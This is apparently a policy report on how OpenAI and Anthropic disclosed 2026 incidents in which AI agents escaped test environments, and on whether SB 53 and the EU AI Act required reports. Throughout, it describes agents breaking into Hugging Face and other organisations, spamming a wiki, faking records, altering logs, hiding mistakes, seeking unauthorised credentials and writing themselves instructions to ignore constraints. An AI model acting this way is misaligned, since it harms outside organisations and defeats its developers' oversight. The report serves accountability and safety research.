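In its 5 September statement, OpenAI described the wiki incident as a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and compared it with cases it had already shared. It also said the industry did not yet have a "clear standard" for reporting misalignment, as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

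The comparison with earlier cases is partly fair, because ten days before, OpenAI had published an account of a similar message board on its own infrastructure. But the wiki belonged to somebody else, and the agents there had been doing an ordinary web-search task. People had often dismissed earlier misconduct as a by-product of cybersecurity tests, in which developers ask models to carry out attacks. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the wiki suggested the problem might not be confined to such tests. The incident was therefore relevant to judging how widespread the behaviour was.

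The claim about standards also needs qualifying. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines for several kinds of incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. But neither document gives an obvious deadline for reporting strange behaviour that does no measurable harm, so OpenAI's staff may really have had no clear rule for this case.

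OpenAI treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident, for which companies have well-established procedures, and the wiki case as more like a research finding. The line between the two is debatable. The agents also tried to tamper with the wiki, and Olejnik considered this a hacking attempt, but OpenAI did not. If OpenAI had agreed, the wiki case might have gone to its security team and become public much sooner.

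OpenAI also said that claims its legal team had discouraged an investigation were false. Four people told Reuters that some of the company's investigators had wanted to look at a broader pattern of agent activity and had met resistance from others at OpenAI, including legal advisers. Nolan writes that unnamed employees also described pressure from executives to keep quiet. OpenAI's denial leaves open whether anyone outside the legal team discouraged an investigation.

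### What Congress and the Commission heard

In his letter of 10 August, which more than two dozen members of Congress signed, Casar asked OpenAI 23 questions. In question 13, he asked how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised boundary during training, evaluation or everyday use at the company. He also asked how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to a government body, an affected third party or the public. The wiki activity fits the description of acting outside an authorised boundary well, because the agents had permission to read the internet but not to write on it.

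OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline in the letter. It promised to monitor its systems more closely and said that it was building "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. In his response, Casar quoted a footnote from OpenAI's reply that mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". He complained that OpenAI had not described these activities or said how many there were.

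Those words could refer to the wiki, where agents were active in both months. They could equally refer to the message board inside OpenAI, which dates from the same period and had been publicly described by the company five days earlier. A reader who didn't already know about the wiki would assume they meant the message board. If OpenAI did mean the wiki, the footnote was accurate but gave Congress no way to learn that the wiki existed.

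Casar also wrote that the reply named no law enforcement or government agency with which OpenAI had shared information about the Hugging Face breach. Five days later OpenAI said it was "working with dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide on these issues". Both statements can be true, because a company can discuss AI safety with an agency without reporting a particular incident to it.

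One regulator, the European Commission, did receive a report on the wiki. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this but would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If OpenAI sent the report before 31 August, it told a European regulator about the wiki without telling American lawmakers, as Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, suspected. If it sent the report after 4 September, the Commission, like everyone else, probably learned about the wiki from the press.

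### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises examining the Hugging Face breach. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, the private evaluator, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

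The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. The wiki activity ended four days before that period, and the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure for six days after it. According to Nolan, OpenAI set the investigation's terms. The starting date may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI's timeline shows that agents gained much greater access to an internal service on 26 June. But starting then also kept the investigators from tracing the message boards back to May. Casar notes that METR itself listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question.

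Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing *The New York Times*, told OpenAI on 9 September that the company had given the investigators access to data on only one week. The dates in the published report cover 18 days. Access changed during the investigation, which may explain the difference. OpenAI provided a more comprehensive set of transcripts on 15 and 16 August, after the investigators had noted gaps in an earlier report (METR, 2026). The investigators wrote that the additional transcripts had greatly strengthened the result.

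OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is a valuable assurance about the material they saw, but Casar objects that they didn't see all of the models' output and couldn't rule out errors in their own AI-assisted analysis.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. That seems too harsh, since the investigators established several facts that embarrassed OpenAI, including the number of agents involved. David Krueger of the University of Montreal argued more persuasively that METR's access depends entirely on OpenAI, so its staff have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it.

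### Anthropic and three organisations

Anthropic separately disclosed incidents involving three outside organisations. In December 2026, Reuters, citing a Bloomberg story, reported that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

Casar and his colleagues sent letters to Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day. They asked Anthropic how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised container, whether the company had told any government body, affected party or the public, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic's reply did not address these questions or include the logs they had asked for, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office.

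The missing answers limit what anyone can conclude from Anthropic's disclosure. The incidents involving three organisations could be the full extent of the problem, or they could be only those in which an outsider was affected and would have had to be told anyway. A company's own count of boundary violations, including those that stayed inside its network, would help show which is true, but neither company gave Congress one.

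### Where the information stopped

The table applies the five steps of a report to the incidents at both companies.

| Step | Hugging Face breach | German wiki | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the event | One team saw early signs in late May; no alert led OpenAI to the attack until 19 July | Probably by 22 June | Done, for the cases it disclosed |
| Class it as reportable | Not in May or early July; done by 21 July | OpenAI apparently saw it as a research finding | Done, for the cases it disclosed |
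| Pass it up inside the firm | Failed: leaders on 5 July didn't know what the team had seen | Uncertain: some officials knew weeks before 4 September | Done, for the cases it disclosed |
| Send it in full and on time | Public statement two days after the alert; no logs for Congress | Nothing public until the press had the story; date of the EU report unknown | No count of other events for Congress |
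| Use it | Officials asked for a briefing, records and answers | The Commission stayed in contact with OpenAI | Members of Congress asked for more |

For the wiki, the second, third and fourth steps are hard to tell apart without knowing what happened at OpenAI between June and September. If the employees who visited the site told nobody senior, the company needs a better way to pass warnings up. If executives knew in August and decided to wait, a better internal process would have changed little, because the people who could publish the information already had it.

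### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment. It covers new ways in which models act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

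- cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, within 12 business days;
- cases that need a larger investigation, which take longer and generally involve third parties.

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees who think a case should be made public can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled. The company says it leans towards disclosure when it is unsure how significant an incident is, and it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

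If an employee had flagged the wiki on 22 June under these rules, OpenAI would have published the case by 30 June on the fastest track. With a minor investigation, the deadline would have been about 8 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. Von Arx doubts that the attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. This is possible, but a warning from OpenAI's own infrastructure in May had also failed to reach the right people. Publishing the case would have helped mainly by making the company's leaders pay attention.

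But the wiki belonged to a third party, so that incident might well have gone on the third track, along with the Hugging Face breach. The framework's firm targets therefore apply mostly to incidents that stay inside OpenAI. The targets are still useful, because outsiders are least likely to discover those incidents, but they give the least help to people whose systems an agent has entered.

The framework addresses several of the earlier failures. Employees who notice something odd now have somewhere to report it, and they no longer need to decide whether it is a security incident. But OpenAI still makes the final decision. If executives want to keep a case quiet, an appeal to senior leadership goes to the people who may be causing the delay.

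OpenAI released six cases with the framework. In some, models hid mistakes or made up data, as Constantin (2026) describes in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. In others, models sought credentials they weren't authorised to use, uploaded files to public websites or exchanged messages between training exercises that should have been separate. The earliest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the public heard of it. Like Tesla's batch of late crash reports, a sudden release of old cases shows both that a company has improved its reporting and that it had a backlog.

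Ten days later, Axios reported that tens of thousands of episodes were under review. The number of reportable incidents could be smaller, because many episodes may be harmless or repeat the same behaviour. One of OpenAI's six cases, for example, covered 27 instances in which a model had written itself instructions to ignore its normal constraints. But even grouping 20,000 episodes in batches of 27 would leave about 740 cases, and a team that published one every business day would need almost three years. Developers will have to summarise most of them, and their choice of categories will largely determine what outsiders can learn.

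### The EU's questions

By mid-October the Commission had sought information beyond OpenAI's report on the wiki, asking both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies, possibly that month. Whether the law required them to report these incidents is disputed.

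Regnier had said in September that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. This suggests that officials were reading the wiki report for its content. They also have more leverage than Casar. The Commission can fine a developer that supplies incomplete information, while Casar could do little more than write again if OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer his questions.

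Even so, the Commission asked its questions about agents after the incidents were public. A regulator with strong powers to ask questions still needs a reason to use them, and in these cases most of the reasons came from a hacked company, a few researchers and journalists.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

OpenAI and Anthropic handled another discovery very differently. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before they told the public, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026), published on 5 December. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

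This information seems to have passed through all five steps. The companies noticed the weaknesses, recognised that they mattered and reported them to a government that could act. On 2 December, three days before the public statement, the US National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

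This report was easier to send than one about the wiki. Software companies have long told the people responsible for a vulnerability before publishing it, so a procedure already existed. The weaknesses were in other people's cryptography, and finding them reflected well on the models. Staying silent would also have endangered the companies themselves, which rely on the same cryptography and brought forward their own switch to the newer standards. When an agent escapes its restrictions, its developer has none of these advantages, because the fault lies in the developer's own model or safeguards and the news can lead to lawsuits and investigations.

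The companies' cooperation over cryptography is therefore weak evidence that they would report their own failures as readily. But it shows that a developer can give a government sensitive information about an unreleased model's abilities without publishing the dangerous details, and that officials can check that information and act on it before the public hears.

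## Did the law require the 2026 incidents to be reported?

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act were the only laws written for frontier AI that were in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The EU law probably required OpenAI to report the breach, although lawyers disagree about whether it covers unreleased models. California's law probably didn't require a report. Neither law clearly required a report about the German wiki incident. New York and Illinois share California's definition of a reportable incident, so their laws would have made little difference even if they had been in force.

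### Four kinds of "critical safety incident"

The definition in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
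- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

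Every category except deception requires actual harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of a company's best model, the theft wouldn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident unless somebody got hurt. A signatory to the EU Code would have five days to report the same theft. In FindLaw's copy of California's whistleblower rules, the category on weights also includes damage to property or loss of property. The theft could therefore count as a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules but not under the rules for company reporting.

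The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* repeats California's wording almost exactly. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard, so any gap in California's definition will soon exist nationwide.

### The Hugging Face breach in California

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's elements in July, soon after OpenAI's announcement, and doubted that the breach met all of them.

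They thought it was debatable whether the agents had been deceptive. The agents had escaped from a closed test environment and stolen the answers to their tasks, but they may only have been using every available means to solve them. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Investigators later found that some agents had faked records or tried to alter logs, which makes deception more likely.

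The breach happened during an evaluation meant to measure how well agents could hack in a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue that it designed the test to elicit hacking and switched off the filters that normally block it. But the law's exception is for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company.

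Catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish. The breach involved two of the listed kinds of conduct, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, but Arnold and Llerena considered it too remote from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. They also pointed out that most improvements in a model's abilities make its actions potentially more consequential. A reasonable reply is that an agent able to break into one company without instructions might break into a more important one. The law doesn't define "materially". If a developer's estimate of the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, its lawyers could describe the increase as tenfold or the new risk as still tiny.

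Because a reportable incident must meet every element, a company can think it likely that most are met and still conclude that it has no duty to report. Suppose its lawyers estimate a 70 per cent chance of deception, an 80 per cent chance that the evaluation exception doesn't apply, and a 30 per cent chance of materially increased catastrophic risk. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the law requires a report is about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3).

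The German wiki is a weaker case:

| Element | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer | Probable, given the faked records and attempts to alter logs | Doubtful: agents posted without permission, but on a public site |
| Subverting controls or monitoring | Yes | Arguably: agents that should have worked separately shared ways to cheat |
| Outside a test designed to elicit this | Probably | Yes: the agents had an ordinary web-search task |
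| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Unlikely |

The deception element can also exclude a serious break-in that happens by mistake. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed credentials it believed were within the test's scope. If so, the model deceived nobody. California's definition then wouldn't cover the event, however much access the model gained, even though the companies were just as exposed as if it had used deception.

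OpenAI may still have told California about the Hugging Face breach. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* page links to a portal that accepts both incident reports and the regular summaries of risk from internal use. If OpenAI assessed what the breach meant for catastrophic risk, it had to include that assessment in a summary. Both kinds of report are confidential, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI sent.

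### The definition New York gave up

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a broader reporting requirement. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the incidents it covered: autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, theft or escape of a model's weights, critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. Developers had to report such an incident if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

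The Hugging Face breach involved both unrequested behaviour and a failure of controls, and the wiki involved at least unrequested behaviour. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether each event showed an increased risk, but not whether the increase was material or whether the agents had deceived anyone. The breach would probably have qualified, but the wiki might not have.

The governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The compromise kept several of New York's provisions but adopted California's definition of an incident and moved the start date to January 2027. The legislature's version would have taken effect 90 days after signature. The governor signed in December 2025, so that version's wider trigger for reporting would have applied by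 the end of March 2026, before either incident.

### What counts as serious in the EU

The EU AI Act has a simpler test. DLA Piper (2025) quotes its definition of a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
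- serious harm to property or the environment.

Serious harm to one person is enough to meet the Act's definition, even without deception or catastrophic risk, but the harm must already have happened. Two of the results listed in the definition are plausible in the Hugging Face case. If the agents reached personal data, the breach may have infringed data-protection law. Hugging Face could also argue that the attack seriously harmed its property, though the Act doesn't explain how serious the harm must be or whether a compromised server counts. DLA Piper notes that the industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as vague.

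OpenAI had a more direct reason to report because it had signed the Code of Practice, which sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required the breach to be reported but may not require it for future incidents. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office.

The wiki incident fits the definition poorly, since thousands of unwanted posts on a largely dormant site are a nuisance but hardly serious harm to property. Hennis (2026) places it below the Act's threshold in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, and The Next Web found that it didn't fit the Code's categories cleanly either. OpenAI filed a report anyway, which Hennis treats as possibly voluntary in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

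Yet OpenAI filed no formal report after its models escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv and Soares both say the Act required a report, but Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. This incident may therefore have met the threshold for reporting, while the one OpenAI did report may not have. In late November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

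### Does the Act reach an unreleased model?

Even a serious incident may fall outside Article 55 if the developer never placed the model on the EU market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) bases this argument on the Act's definitions. The term "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A model still in testing may therefore not legally be a general-purpose AI model, and its developer may not yet be a provider of it.

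Article 2(8) of the Act separately exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes reaches real systems, so the exemption might not apply. A developer could reply that it planned a laboratory test and that an accident doesn't turn it into a real-world one.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that lawyers have no clear consensus on models still in testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers say the research exemption puts such tests outside the Act's scope.

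*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that companies can't assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope. The Act's Recital 97 partly supports this view. It says the duties shouldn't apply to a developer's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that the duties can apply to other internal uses. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

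The Commission also reads the Act broadly. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risk "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

The difference matters most for a model that a developer decides not to release. Suppose a model escapes from a test in July and its developer had planned to release it in October. On the Commission's reading, the duties already apply in July. On the narrow reading, they don't, and they never will if the developer cancels the release because of the escape. Developers would then never have to report on the models they consider too dangerous to sell. This is a good reason to prefer the Commission's reading, but a court would also want the text to support it.

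The problem only partly applies to the Hugging Face breach because the breach involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, Article 55 already applied to it. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's technical report blamed a model that the Act may not cover.

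California's law clearly covers the model, because it applies to any company that has trained a frontier model or started to, and its incident form includes a question about whether the event involved internal use. However, the law probably doesn't cover the event. EU law covers more events, but it may not apply to the model.

### A failure of risk assessment

Apart from any duty to report incidents, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. On one view, agents that escaped test environments and broke into other companies are evidence that the developers had done this badly, whether or not they reported the incidents afterwards. The Code also commits signatories to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident.

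This argument is strongest when a released model was involved. If only an exempt research model escaped, the Commission would have to show what the escape revealed about the developer's assessment of a model it sold. That may be possible when both models run in the same test environment with the same monitoring, because a weakness in those controls can affect both.

The Commission has not publicly decided whether OpenAI or Anthropic broke the Act. A spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce its safeguards. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent both companies questions after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the Commission's planned formal investigations might not open until January.

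The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the wiki activity. The Commission might therefore find it easier to act on what the companies did or failed to do after that date, such as leaving the RubyGems incident unreported.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can already demand access to models, order safeguards and recall dangerous models from the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, replied in effect that a company can shut down one model and continue with another. A recall also has no effect on a model that was never on sale.

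### Near misses

If the agents had escaped in the same way but Hugging Face's defences had kept them out, the AI Act's definition would not have covered the incident, because there would have been no serious harm. California's definition would have covered it only if the attempt met every element of the deception category. Under the EU Code, the developer itself would have decided whether the near miss was serious enough to require an early update of its risk report.

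Korea's guidelines for financial companies make concern a sufficient reason to report, according to Schwab and colleagues. A company therefore doesn't have to establish that harm occurred before reporting. The guidelines are voluntary and cover financial companies that use AI, so they wouldn't have applied to OpenAI.

Schwab and colleagues also cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU rules by Gomez and others. Neither regime requires reports of near misses, counts related incidents together when each is below the threshold, or allows a case to be escalated because the possible harm would be irreversible. Combining incidents could have mattered in 2026. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they had interacted with RubyGems, used a forbidden message board and filled a wiki with posts. These earlier events looked minor individually, but together they showed agents repeatedly getting past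 their restrictions.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns high-risk systems, describes the reporting duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns. If the duty applies only after serious harm has occurred, a report comes too late to protect the first victim, though it can still alert an authority to the risk of further harm.

### Needing the report to know whether to report

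The deception category is somewhat circular. To decide whether it applies, someone has to know whether the agents hid their actions, how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how hard they were to stop. Arnold and Llerena list most of these among the questions a good incident report would answer. They argue that a report should produce this information and that the law shouldn't require a company to have it before reporting.

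*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* finds a similar problem in Europe, where an incident is labeled "serious" through a process that starts only after someone has already treated it as serious. In California, the report must explain why the event qualifies, so a company that is unsure must either argue, against its own interest, that the event qualifies or send no report.

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its agents on 20 July. If California's 15-day reporting deadline had started then, it would have ended on 4 August, before OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. OpenAI would have had to decide whether the law required it to report the breach before its investigation was finished, or argue that the deadline hadn't started because it hadn't yet discovered a "critical safety incident".

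The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois law will partly fix this by letting the deadline start when a company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. But that belief has to cover every element of the definition, including deception and catastrophic risk. A company that knows its agent hacked somebody, but hasn't checked whether the agent deceived the company's staff, may not have that belief. It has a reason not to check, because finding deception could start the deadline.

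NHTSA's order on automated vehicles largely avoids the circle, because companies don't have to judge the cause of a crash before they report it.

### The case for narrow triggers

A wider trigger could produce many reports. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. A developer that did 1,000 similar runs a year would have 1,900 events to report if they occurred at the same rate. Those ten runs may have been unusual, but a regulator with a small staff could easily miss an important case among so many, as NHTSA did with the trooper's report on the Cobalt.

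Writing reports also takes engineers' time when they may still be trying to contain an incident. Arnold and Llerena accept this and suggest that companies send a short notice first and the details after they have resolved the event. They would also let companies combine some reports and send them at regular intervals. They would use narrow triggers for demanding reports and wider ones for brief reports. By that standard, California has the wrong combination, since it requires only a brief report but has a very narrow trigger.

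A company that faces a fine should be able to tell whether it has a duty to report. That is a better argument for clear triggers than for narrow ones, and California's deception category is narrow but still unclear. A duty to report whenever an agent enters another organisation's computers without permission would be wider and much easier to apply. It would cover Hugging Face and the Gemini case without requiring anyone to establish what the model believed, although lawyers could still disagree about whether it covers a wiki that anyone can edit.

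How broad the reporting trigger should be also depends on what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that existing proposals have different and even conflicting policy goals. A trigger based on harm makes sense if the main aim is to hold companies responsible for harm, but it misses most of what an authority wants to know if the aim is to learn about new behaviour before it hurts anyone.

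Legislators may have to revise these definitions as they learn which events matter, and Arnold and Llerena want agencies to be able to revise them by regulation. From 2028, New York's new office will recommend changes to the state's law every year. California's Department of Technology must review three of SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but "critical safety incident" isn't one of them.

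## How much can the public see?

Incident reports under the EU and California laws are confidential, so the public depends mainly on what developers publish about their own models and on databases that volunteers and computer programs compile from the news. Developers' documents are detailed but cover tests much better than events, and the databases include only events that reached the press.

### What a system card contains

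Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day as the release announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The card covers whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons or speed up AI research, how well it can hack, how it responds to harmful requests and how it behaves as an agent. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also had chapters on cheating during training, escapes from test environments and the model's welfare.

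Some of the results are unflattering, which suggests that Anthropic did not publish them only as advertising. In tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds to its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

Outside testers contribute to the cards, but they often examine only a narrow question. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tried it on five tasks to judge how much it could speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR did not assess the model's alignment, but Anthropic's release announcement mentions METR's testing just before the model's record score on Anthropic's own alignment audit. A hurried reader could think METR had assessed alignment too.

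A reader may also struggle to tell how close a model came to a danger threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the next threshold for biological risk, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it.

Cards differ a lot between companies. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones, and suggested that every lab run every test that any lab runs. This is one blogger's opinion, and length is a poor measure of candour, but models are hard to compare when companies run different tests.

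In 2025, some model cards were late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its model card weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, so releasing one without a report can now break the law.

### What a card leaves out

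A system card describes a model the company is releasing, so it usually contains little about models the company uses only internally. Anthropic covers some of this in a separate *Risk Report* (August 2026), which has notes on unreleased models and an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. The public version contains redactions.

Cards can also go out of date, because companies change a model's safeguards after release. Anthropic revises some of its cards when this happens. The changelog in *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of that model's card, records that Anthropic changed one set of safeguards and rewrote the passages about them. The later version of the Claude Opus 4.6 card corrects a test result. After removing leaked answers and re-running 11 problems, Anthropic found that the model still solved eight. People who have already read a card benefit from such revisions only if they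 go back to it.

Even an honest card can't include an event nobody at the company has noticed. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic published the model's card in February but didn't discover the incident until August.

Anthropic began reviewing its old tests after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. On 30 July, it disclosed incidents at three organisations in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that had also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which included the January incident, while preparing transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude. According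 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The wider search makes it much less likely that Anthropic has overlooked a similar break-in, but a Claude model did the second stage of the review and could have missed something too. The search also shows that a company can publish an incomplete count in good faith.

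Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk during the same weeks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reported that the company had judged an earlier model, Fable 5, to pose "very low" alignment risk. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low" because of the recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. At least one of those incidents had happened six months before the July card came out.

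### Why a rate needs its count, and a count its rate

Suppose a card reports that a model tried to leave its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs of an adversarial test, which is designed to provoke bad behaviour. That would mean 1,500 attempts if the developer ran the test 100,000 times, but 15 if it ran the test 1,000 times. The rate itself depends on how strongly the test encouraged the model to leave.

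Readers cannot tell from either figure what happened in any single run. The card would report 1.5 per cent whether all 1,500 attempts were harmless requests that a firewall blocked or one of them was a break-in at a hospital.

Published figures for similar behaviour vary widely. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026), O'Rahilly and Kaviani gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes (closed test environments), with something helpful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in only six of 141,006 runs, according to InfoQ's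 *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026).

| Figure | Conditions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Rahilly and Kaviani's test | Weak sandbox with a temptation outside | The model reached outside | 20–33% |
| The British institute's test of Mythos 5 | Hacking test with internet access deliberately on | Unsanctioned actions with real effects | 21% |
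| Anthropic's July review | Old hacking tests that might have had internet access | Break-ins at real organisations | 0.004% |

Someone who saw only the last column would probably worry least about the bottom row, which covers break-ins at three organisations. The British figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 43 runs. If the institute ran the test many more times, the rate could plausibly settle anywhere between about 11 and 35 per cent.

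A result of zero can be just as hard to interpret. A model that escapes in 0.3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of not escaping at all in 1,000 runs. A developer that sees no escapes in 1,000 runs therefore can't confidently rule out a rate of 0.3 per cent, which would mean 30,000 escapes in ten million sessions under similar conditions.

Rates are most useful for comparing models on the same test. To judge how dangerous the behaviour is, a reader also needs the number of runs, the conditions, and an account of the worst episodes.

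### When a model recognises a test

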